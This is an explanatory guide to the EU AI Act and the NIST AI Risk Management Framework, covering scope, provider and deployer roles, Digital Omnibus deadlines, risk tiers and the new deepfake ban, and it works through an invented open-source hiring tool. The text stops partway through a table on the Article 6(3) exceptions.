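# Managing AI risk under the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

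## What the EU AI Act and the NIST framework are

The EU AI Act is a European Union law that places duties on those who develop, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI). The heaviest duties apply to uses where a mistake can do serious damage, such as hiring, policing and medical devices. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It describes how an organisation can find, measure and reduce the risks of its AI systems.

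The EU AI Act and the NIST framework involve much the same day-to-day work. Under either one, a small company with a tool that ranks job applications would write down what the tool is for, look for ways it could hurt people, test it, keep records and watch what happens after release. If the company skipped this work, an EU regulator could fine it or order the tool off the market once the relevant rules apply. The NIST framework gives no authority that power, though a customer could still require the company by contract to follow the framework.

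The EU has amended the Act once, in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed several others, so some deadlines in guides written before then are out of date.

### A product-safety law and a voluntary guide

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies the approach of European product-safety law to high-risk AI. In broad terms, legislators set requirements for a kind of product. The manufacturer shows that its product meets them, through a procedure called conformity assessment, and puts the CE marking on it. Public authorities then check what is on sale and can order a recall. The Act also uses much of the vocabulary of product-safety law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines conformity assessment, CE marking, recall and market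 surveillance.

The fit is imperfect because the Act protects more than physical safety. Article 1, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lists fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It is much harder to test whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly than whether a toy has a sharp edge, and people disagree about what the test for fairness should be.

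Each Member State sets its own rules on penalties for breaching the requirements, within limits set by the Act. Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, can also fine the providers of certain systems directly. If a provider resists an investigation or an order, the Office can add a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day.

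The EU AI Act's binding rules were unusual. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world had mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance. Its executive summary describes it as suitable for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. Part 1 explains how to think about AI risk and lists what makes a system trustworthy, such as being reliable, secure, explainable and fair. Part 2 groups the practical work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

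The NIST framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, which makes the framework easy to adopt in very different settings. As a result, two companies can both follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same system. In the AI Act, EU legislators made some of those decisions in advance by banning certain uses of AI and setting fixed requirements for others.

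### What "risk" means in each text

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. NIST similarly defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but adds that the consequences of AI can be positive as well as negative.

Neither definition gives a formula for combining probability and severity. Suppose a transcription tool gets one word in fifty wrong, and a medical triage tool misses one heart attack in a hundred thousand cases. Someone who multiplied probability by a severity score might rate the two about equally, but most people would worry far more about the triage tool. "Combination" and "composite measure" allow either view, so anyone assessing risk has to choose a scale and be ready to defend it.

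The texts also differ on whose losses count. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and to the other public interests in Article 1. NIST counts harm to organisations as well as to individuals, communities, society and the planet. A company that follows the framework can therefore record damage to its own reputation as a risk, although the Act is not meant to prevent that damage.

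### Systems, models, providers and deployers

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The key word, "infers", covers machine learning and also older expert systems that reason from rules and facts people have encoded, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. NIST's definition is similar but puts less emphasis on inference.

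A model is a component of a system. The weights of a large language model, which are the numbers it learned in training, are not a system on their own, but a chatbot that combines them with a user interface and sometimes filters is. The distinction matters because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different systems.

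Duties then depend on a person's role. The provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A provider need not charge money, since the European Commission's copy of the definition reads "whether for payment or free of charge". The deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If a software firm sells a triage tool to a hospital, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built the tool for its own use would be both.

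The NIST framework has no equivalent division of roles. It uses the term "AI actors", taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for anyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system. Because the framework is voluntary and assigns no legal duties, it can define roles more loosely.

### The Act's four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

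- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High risk:** systems for sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, and safety components of certain regulated products must meet a full set of requirements before they go on the market.
- **Transparency risk:** people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, or that a realistic image is artificial.
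- **Minimal risk:** everything else carries no requirements specific to its tier.

While preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into the lowest tier. That estimate is probably too high today because it predates the spread of chatbots and image generators, which are subject to transparency duties. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers whatever the tier, so the Commission goes slightly too far when it describes minimal-risk systems as free of any requirements. Since the Digital Omnibus, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level.

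The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from its risk tiers. The duties on their providers are heavier for the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the whole EU market.

### Where the two texts came from

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the Member States, reached an informal agreement in December 2023. Parliament formally approved the text in March 2024 and the Council did so in May. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, which helps explain why these models fit awkwardly into a scheme built around how AI is used.

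In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risk. NIST asked the public for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts before releasing version 1.0 in January 2023. A revision is under way. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

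On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in federal agencies' communications, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing laws kept their wording, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Both terms are therefore in use for the same technology.

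### What applies now and what comes later

The EU is phasing the Act in. The dates here come from the Official Journal text of the Digital Omnibus. For provisions the Omnibus did not change, they come from the consolidated Article 113 and the Act's 2024 text.

| Date | What applies from then | Date before the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions | Same |
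| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on authorities and penalties | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | All provisions without a date of their own, including most transparency duties | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None (new ban) |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated output, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
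| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III (sensitive uses such as employment, education and law enforcement) | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I (regulated products such as medical devices) | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same |
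| 31 December 2030 | AI components of the EU's large IT systems listed in Annex X | Same |

As of December 2026, the Act's prohibitions, transparency duties and duties for general-purpose models apply, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, so providers of general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before the Commission could act on a breach.

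Some summaries get the details wrong. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes the duty to mark AI-generated output as postponed to December 2026. The text in the Official Journal gives the extra four months only to systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, so a provider who launched an image generator that September did not get them.

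For public authorities, the date to plan for is 2 August 2030, as given in the Official Journal. The European Commission gives 31 December 2030 in its answers to common questions, possibly because it confused this date with the one for large IT systems. A copy of the 2024 text from DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, already has 2 August 2030, although the date is sometimes presented as a product of the Digital Omnibus.

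The Digital Omnibus did change the treatment of high-risk systems already on the market. The 2024 text largely exempted systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, until their design changed significantly. The cut-off is now the day the high-risk rules start to apply. Only one unit has to be on the market before then, because later units of the same type and model share the exemption, according to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law. A firm that lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements. Many of these exemptions may not last long, since most software changes often, but the effect of the delay still extends beyond the sixteen months between the old date and the new one.

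### Why the dates moved, and the dispute over the delay

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III requirements would have begun to apply.

The main reason was that technical standards were late. The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the law does not specify how to measure accuracy for a CV-sorting tool. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply. Without them, each provider would have had to interpret the requirements alone, without knowing whether the authorities would agree.

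Many Member States also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating those authorities. When FPF checked after the Omnibus passed, only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had fully notified the Commission of their single points of contact, and three more notifications awaited a final national decision. In the recitals, the European Union cites both delays and says that keeping the old date would have made compliance significantly more expensive.

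Critics doubt that a lack of time was the main problem. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time.

The text largely supports Raposo on Annex III systems. Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus amended only Article 10, on data, and Article 11, on technical documentation. A company with a hiring tool will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026, though small companies will get some relief on paperwork. FPF, which is less critical than Raposo, also concludes that the Omnibus left the core obligations unchanged.

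But the Omnibus made more than cosmetic changes for makers of regulated products. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Omnibus left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. It also instructed the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where other product laws already protect people well enough that some of the Act's requirements need not apply.

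The sixteen-month delay may be enough if the Act's requirements are sound and providers merely lacked the means to meet them. If the requirements are excessive, as Raposo believes, the delay does little for anyone who must eventually comply. Either way, job applicants and others whom the rules should protect have to wait longer for that protection.

The standards may also not be ready in time. The European Commission originally proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council settled on fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan around. But if the standards are late again, the requirements will apply without them on 2 December 2027, unless the EU amends the law a second time.

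## Finding out whether the Act covers a project, and in what role

The new dates matter to a project only if the Act covers it. A team can find out by answering five questions in order. The NIST framework has no equivalent test, since anyone may follow it.

| Question | Where to look | What the answer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Article 3(1) | If not, the rules for AI systems do not apply |
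| Is there a link to the EU? | Article 2(1) | If not, the Act does not apply |
| Has anyone placed it on the market or put it into service? | Article 3(9) to (11) | If not, it has no provider yet |
| Does an exemption fit? | Article 2(6), (8), (10) and (12) | Each one covers only some systems, stages or people |
| Who is the provider, and who the deployer? | Articles 3(3), 3(4) and 25 | Which duties fall on whom |

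In an invented example, two volunteers in the EU maintain an open-source tool that ranks job applicants. They trained it on past hiring decisions, and it shows recruiters the ranked list on a web page. Anyone can download it free from a public repository, where the instructions describe it as a tool for shortlisting. A firm of 40 people, also in the EU, uses it on its own applicants. The maintainers have no contact with the firm and earn nothing from the tool. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among its examples of high-risk uses, so it matters a lot whether the tool has a provider and, if so, who that is.

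### Is it an AI system?

The Act covers only systems that meet the definition in Article 3(1), according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to update them as new cases come up, according to the Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. A project team can cite the guidelines to support its reading of the definition, but a court could still disagree.

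Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after release, so one that never does can still qualify. Its autonomy can be of "varying levels", so a tool that only advises a recruiter can qualify too. Most doubtful cases depend on whether the system infers its outputs. The maintainers' tool does, because it applies patterns learned from data.

A script that awards two points for a degree and one for each year of experience is probably outside the Act, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. But expert systems also count as AI systems, and the European Commission lists sorting, searching and matching among the operations they may use. A project with a long, hand-written rule base may therefore be covered even if it uses no machine learning.

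If the maintainers had published only the weights of their small ranking model, they would not have released an AI system or a general-purpose model. They might still have had obligations as suppliers of a component. The web page that displays the ranking turns the model into a system. AI agents usually count as systems for the same reason.

### Is there a link to the EU?

Under Article 2(1), the Act covers providers who place a system on the EU market or put it into service there, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU, as well as importers, distributors and some product manufacturers. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them.

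The maintainers and the firm are both in the EU, so they can settle the question of location quickly. It takes more thought for a volunteer in Brazil with a similar tool. Suppose a company in Lyon hires a recruitment agency in Canada, and the agency runs the Brazilian tool and sends back a ranked list. The Act covers the agency because the company uses the tool's output in the EU, even though nobody ran the tool there. The European Commission's *Recital 22* describes a similar arrangement, in which an EU operator contracts work to an operator abroad, and gives preventing circumvention of the Act as a reason for the rule.

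The volunteer's own position is less clear. Article 2(1)(c) requires only that the output be used in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". A volunteer who never thought about European users would therefore be covered under the article's wording but not under the recital's. Recitals help to interpret a law but do not override its articles, so relying on the narrower wording would be risky. If the system is high-risk, Article 22 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before making the system available there.

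### Has anyone placed it on the market or put it into service?

The developer of an AI system becomes a provider only when they place it on the market or put it into service. These two steps have different conditions.

Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. A company that gives away an app to win customers for a paid one meets that test. However, Article 3 does not define "commercial".

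The European Commission writes that an open-source release can count as placing on the market, and that supply can be commercial even when it is free. It was answering a question about general-purpose models, but the Act's definition of "placing on the market" is the same for AI systems. The Commission does not fully explain when a free release is commercial.

The European Commission's *Recital 103*, on open-source components, is better evidence. A developer monetises a component by charging for it, selling technical support or other related services, or using personal data for anything beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting a component in an open repository does not in itself count as monetising it. Legislators wrote the recital to limit the open-source exceptions, so it does not define commercial activity directly. Still, it would be strange to call a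 release commercial if nobody monetises it and no business backs it.

The recital does not mention donations, so it is unclear whether they count as monetisation. A gift with nothing promised in return is unlike anything on the recital's list, but the list is open-ended because it also covers components "otherwise monetised". A project that depends on regular payments from companies using its software is in a weaker position than one with a donation button.

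Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use directly to a deployer, or for one's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose. The supply need not be commercial, so a charity that builds a triage tool and gives it to a hospital puts it into service even if the charity does no business. An employer that builds a hiring tool for its own staff also puts it into service, so the Act can cover systems that are only used in-house.

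### Which exemptions apply, and where they stop

**Scientific research.** Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, including their output. A CV ranker that a university group builds to study how such tools treat women's applications would qualify. If the personnel office then used the ranker to shortlist lecturers, research would no longer be its sole purpose.

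The exemption depends on why a system was built, so it does not cover every tool in a laboratory. Recital 25, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, keeps any other AI system used for research within the Act. Releasing research software can also bring it under the Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) advises researchers to check whether they have a system or model that the Act regulates and whether their own actions make them its provider. The paper warns that the Act's definition of an AI system differs from researchers' usage. A group that thinks it is sharing a model with a small demonstration page may legally be sharing a system.

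**Development before release.** Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until someone places the system on the market or puts it into service. Both companies and universities can use this exemption, since ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development* includes product-oriented work. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

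The maintainers can therefore tune their ranker on invented CVs for as long as they like. If an employer lets them try it on real applicants for a month, they need to follow the Act's rules for real-world tests, mainly in Articles 57 and 60. A test that follows those rules does not count as a release.

Open development makes it hard to tell when this exemption ends, because a public repository can expose unfinished code from the first day. The Act has no rule about version numbers, and calling a release "beta" probably does little to preserve the exemption if the maintainers know that employers already rely on it.

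**Personal use.** Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. A job seeker who runs the tool on her own CV has no duties. The exemption covers only deployers, so the maintainers cannot rely on it for publishing the tool, even if they regard that as a hobby.

**Free and open-source systems.** Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency). An open-source chatbot therefore normally has to meet the transparency rules.

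Hartnett (2024) observes in *State of Open* that whether the Act applies to an open-source system depends at least partly on the system's risk classification, so a maintainer has to work out the tier before relying on the open-source exemption. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception "surprisingly limited", and Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". Both descriptions seem fair. Minimal-risk systems have hardly any duties under the Act, so for them the exemption mostly removes the AI literacy duty in Article 4.

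While legislators were still negotiating the Act, a group of organisations argued in EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AIAct* that developing open-source components together and sharing them in public repositories should not make developers subject to the Act's requirements. The recitals on components grant part of this request, but the Act does not give the same protection to a complete tool for a high-risk use.

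### Are the two maintainers the provider?

There is a reasonable argument that the maintainers are the provider. A provider can be a natural person and need not charge anything. The maintainers developed the tool, publish it under their project's name and describe a high-risk purpose in the instructions. Article 2(12) also implies that open-source systems can reach the market as high-risk systems, since it would otherwise have no reason to exclude such systems from its open-source exemption. If the maintainers are not the provider, perhaps nobody has to assess the tool before an employer uses it to reject people, and preventing that is a large part of the Act's purpose.

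However, two volunteers with no customers, paid services or data collection are hard to describe as carrying on a commercial activity. If every free release counted as one, the commercial condition would have no effect. Article 2(12) still makes sense if the volunteers' release doesn't count, because businesses release open-source systems too. The maintainers can also argue that they did not put the tool into service, because they made it available for anyone to take rather than supplying it "directly to the deployer".

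That last argument is the most open to challenge. People who publish hiring software expect employers to run it, and an authority might treat a download as direct supply, particularly if the maintainers had helped the firm install it. Still, the maintainers' position seems stronger as long as they earn nothing and have no dealings with particular users. Neither the Commission's answer on models nor Recital 103 settles the point for a system like theirs.

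If the maintainers are right, the firm does not automatically become the provider. It neither developed the tool nor had it developed, so it is a deployer as long as it runs the tool unchanged. From 2 December 2027 it would have a deployer's duties under Article 26, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system. It would also have to follow the instructions for use, although no provider had written any in the legal sense.

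The high-risk system would then have a deployer but no provider, so nobody would be obliged to carry out a conformity assessment. A town council in the firm's place could not go ahead, because Article 26(8) forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the EU database. That rule doesn't apply to a private firm, but the firm would be using a tool that nobody had been obliged to check, which is a good reason to choose another tool or be ready to take on the provider's work itself.

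### What changes if they sell support

Suppose the maintainers now sell the firm a support contract for €200 a month. The code and the licence stay the same, but Recital 103 lists technical support as a form of monetisation and the maintainers have a customer, so they are almost certainly the provider. Unless the exemption for older systems applies, they will have to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

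The recital makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A firm with 40 staff is too large to qualify. A smaller customer would probably not help the maintainers either, because the exception preserves the benefits of being open-source, and the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover systems placed on the market as high-risk.

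Timing could also hurt the maintainers, because the exemption for older systems covers only those lawfully on the market before the rules start. If they sell their first support contract in 2028, the earlier years of free publication may not count, because the tool was not yet on the market in the legal sense. If an unrelated consultancy sells the support and keeps the money, the maintainers' position probably does not change.

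### How a user or modifier becomes the provider

Even when a system has a provider, someone else can take over that role. The European Commission's *Article 25*, a consolidated text that includes the Digital Omnibus, gives three ways for this to happen:

- putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently;
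- making a substantial modification to such a system, if it remains high-risk;
- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) combines these into one checkbox question. The question covers changes made by downstream deployers, distributors and importers as well as the project's own, a useful reminder to look at what users do with a system.

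A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. This definition works poorly for volunteer software because, if nobody has carried out an initial assessment, any later change that affects compliance could count as substantial.

Guidance from the AI Office may help. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the office was working on guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, meaning the series of suppliers and users behind a finished system.

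The intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A project's public description can therefore determine who has the duties. If the maintainers had published a general document-ranking tool and the firm had used it to rank job applications, the firm would have changed the purpose and could become the provider.

The table shows how other changes to the example would probably come out.

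| What happens | Likely provider | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| The firm runs the free tool unchanged | Probably nobody; possibly the maintainers | Article 3(3) and 3(9) to (11) |
| The maintainers sell the firm support | The maintainers | Article 3(10), Recital 103 |
| The firm pays a contractor to build its own version and uses it under the firm's name | The firm | Article 3(3) |
| The firm retrains the tool on its own past hires | Probably the firm | Article 25(1)(b) or 3(3) |
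| The maintainers sell support, and the firm then offers the tool to other employers under its own brand | The firm, for the rebranded tool | Article 25(1)(a) |

When someone else becomes a system's provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but has to cooperate with the new provider. The Digital Omnibus specifies that this includes, where relevant, handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, for example for testing.

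A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider of a general document-ranking tool could save a good deal of work by adding one sentence to this effect to its instructions. This would not help our maintainers, because their instructions already describe a high-risk use.

### Why suppliers of open-source components owe less

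A provider of a high-risk system often depends on software and models from outside suppliers. Under Article 25(4), the provider and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains can be much more complicated than the roles defined in the Act.

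The duty does not apply to people who make tools, services, processes or components public under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. One practical reason is that volunteers rarely know who has downloaded their code, so they could hardly negotiate a contract with each user. Recital 89 instead encourages them to adopt common documentation practices, such as model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs, and data sheets, which describe datasets in a similar way.

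This relief is wider than the Article 2(12) exemption in one respect, because it still applies when the finished system is high-risk. If the maintainers publish only a component that extracts work history from CVs, and the firm builds a ranking system around it, the firm is the provider of that system. The maintainers do not need a written agreement with the firm.

The maintainers are less certain to get the same relief for the whole ranking tool, because Article 25(4) covers suppliers of "an AI system" but doesn't list AI systems in its open-source exemption. Maintainers who can split their work into components therefore have a legal reason to do so, although the firm that assembles the components then has more work to do.

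## Placing a system in a risk tier

Once a team knows that the Act covers its system and who the provider is, it has to work out which rules apply. The steps run from the strictest rules to the lightest:

1. Check whether Article 5 bans the system or the planned use. If it does, stop there.
2. Check whether the system is a regulated product under Annex I, or a safety component of one, and whether that product needs a third-party assessment. If so, the system is high-risk.
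3. Check whether the intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. If so, the system is high-risk unless an exception in Article 6(3) applies.
4. Whatever the result so far, check whether Article 50 requires the provider or deployer to tell people about the AI.

If nothing applies, the system has no tier-specific duties. The fourth step is for every system that Article 5 allows, because a high-risk system can also have transparency duties. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) turns the rules into a decision tree that allows a system to be both high-risk and subject to transparency duties.

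Article 6, on high-risk systems, required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. The Commission missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even that version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Market surveillance authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, so a provider who disagrees with an example should write down why.

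### What Article 5 bans

The first eight bans cover:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools;
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics;
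- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places.

Several bans have conditions or exceptions, and a system allowed under an exception is usually high-risk. For example, an employer may use AI to infer the emotions of staff only for medical or safety reasons, and such a system is normally high-risk. If the two maintainers of the applicant ranker added a feature that judged applicants' mood from video interviews, the tool would probably go from high-risk to banned.

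The ninth ban applies from 2 December 2026, including to systems already on the market. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the countries that backed such a ban after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*). Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported a ban because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how this material spreads on platforms.

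A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by releasing a system intended for that purpose, or one that meets all of these conditions:

- the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the system's design, training, capabilities or user interface;
- users can produce it without significant technical modification;
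- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

The Act does not specify how often an outcome must recur to be "reproducible". The term presumably covers an outcome that a prompt produces most of the time, but not a one-off image.

### What the new ban may mean for small image projects

An image generator trained on a broad sample of the web can often produce nude pictures of real people unless someone has taken steps to prevent it. Most small projects will therefore depend on their safeguards. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus list measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

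A company that runs a generator on its own servers can use all of these measures, but a project that publishes a downloadable program cannot monitor its users, who may be able to remove an output filter by deleting a few lines of code. Under the recital, safeguards must take account of foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, so a filter that users can switch off in a settings file is unlikely to be enough on its own. Cleaning the training data is harder for users to undo after release, but a project that builds on another developer's model has no control over how that developer trained it.

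Fine-tuning is harder to judge. Retraining a model on nude images takes some skill and is arguably a significant modification. Loading a small add-on file that someone else trained may take a minute. An authority could treat that as foreseeable misuse, while the maintainers could answer that the capability came from the file, not their program.

The recital makes some allowance for open releases. When people get around the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable given the system and how the provider distributes it. Maintainers who cannot recall old copies could still fix the current version and stop offering the old one.

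The ban applies to AI systems, not to model weights alone, and a release with no commercial activity may not count as "placing on the market". The small project most exposed to the ban is probably one that wraps someone else's model in an easy interface and earns money from it. An open-source licence would not exempt it, because the open-source exemption does not cover Article 5.

Testing whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material carries a legal risk. The Act allows this testing only where national law recognises a defence for it, so a small team should find out whether it has that defence before running any such test.

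### High risk through a regulated product

Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Software can be a medical device, so Annex I can apply to a research group that has never built hardware.

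The Digital Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, user assistance or quality control does not count. For example, lift software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would count, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not.

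The change is smaller than it first appears, because a component also counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. That part of the definition was already in the 2024 text. If a fault in the waiting-time software could make the lift move with its doors open, the software would still be a safety component. The Omnibus also excludes products that need a third-party assessment only because of risks that do not affect anyone's health or safety, such as some radio interference.

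Article 6(1) still determines whether AI in machinery is high-risk, but the resulting requirements will be in machinery law and must apply by 2 August 2028.

### High risk through a listed use

Annex III names eight areas and lists specific uses under each. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches one of those uses. The table gives some of them, with similar cases that are outside the list according to the Act or the Commission's draft.

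| Area | Listed uses include | Outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition | Checking that a traveller's face matches their passport |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or water supply | Components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Education | Admissions, marking, detecting cheating during tests | Checking homework for plagiarism |
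| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring of staff | General advertising of a firm as an employer |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance | Rating companies from their balance sheets |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, assessing the reliability of evidence | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications | Verifying travel documents |
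| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing how people vote | Organising the logistics of a campaign |

Providers cannot avoid the high-risk list by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers also cannot avoid the list by splitting a system into modules that together influence a decision about someone. The Commission applies the same reasoning to linked AI agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

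### The exceptions in Article 6(3), and why profiling defeats them

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence decisions and meets one of four conditions. The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. The exceptions do not apply to regulated products.

| Condition | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
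|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam paper for unclear wording | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging unusual marks for a person to review | Working out criteria from past cases and reassessing a new one |
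| Preparatory task | Indexing and translating application files | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

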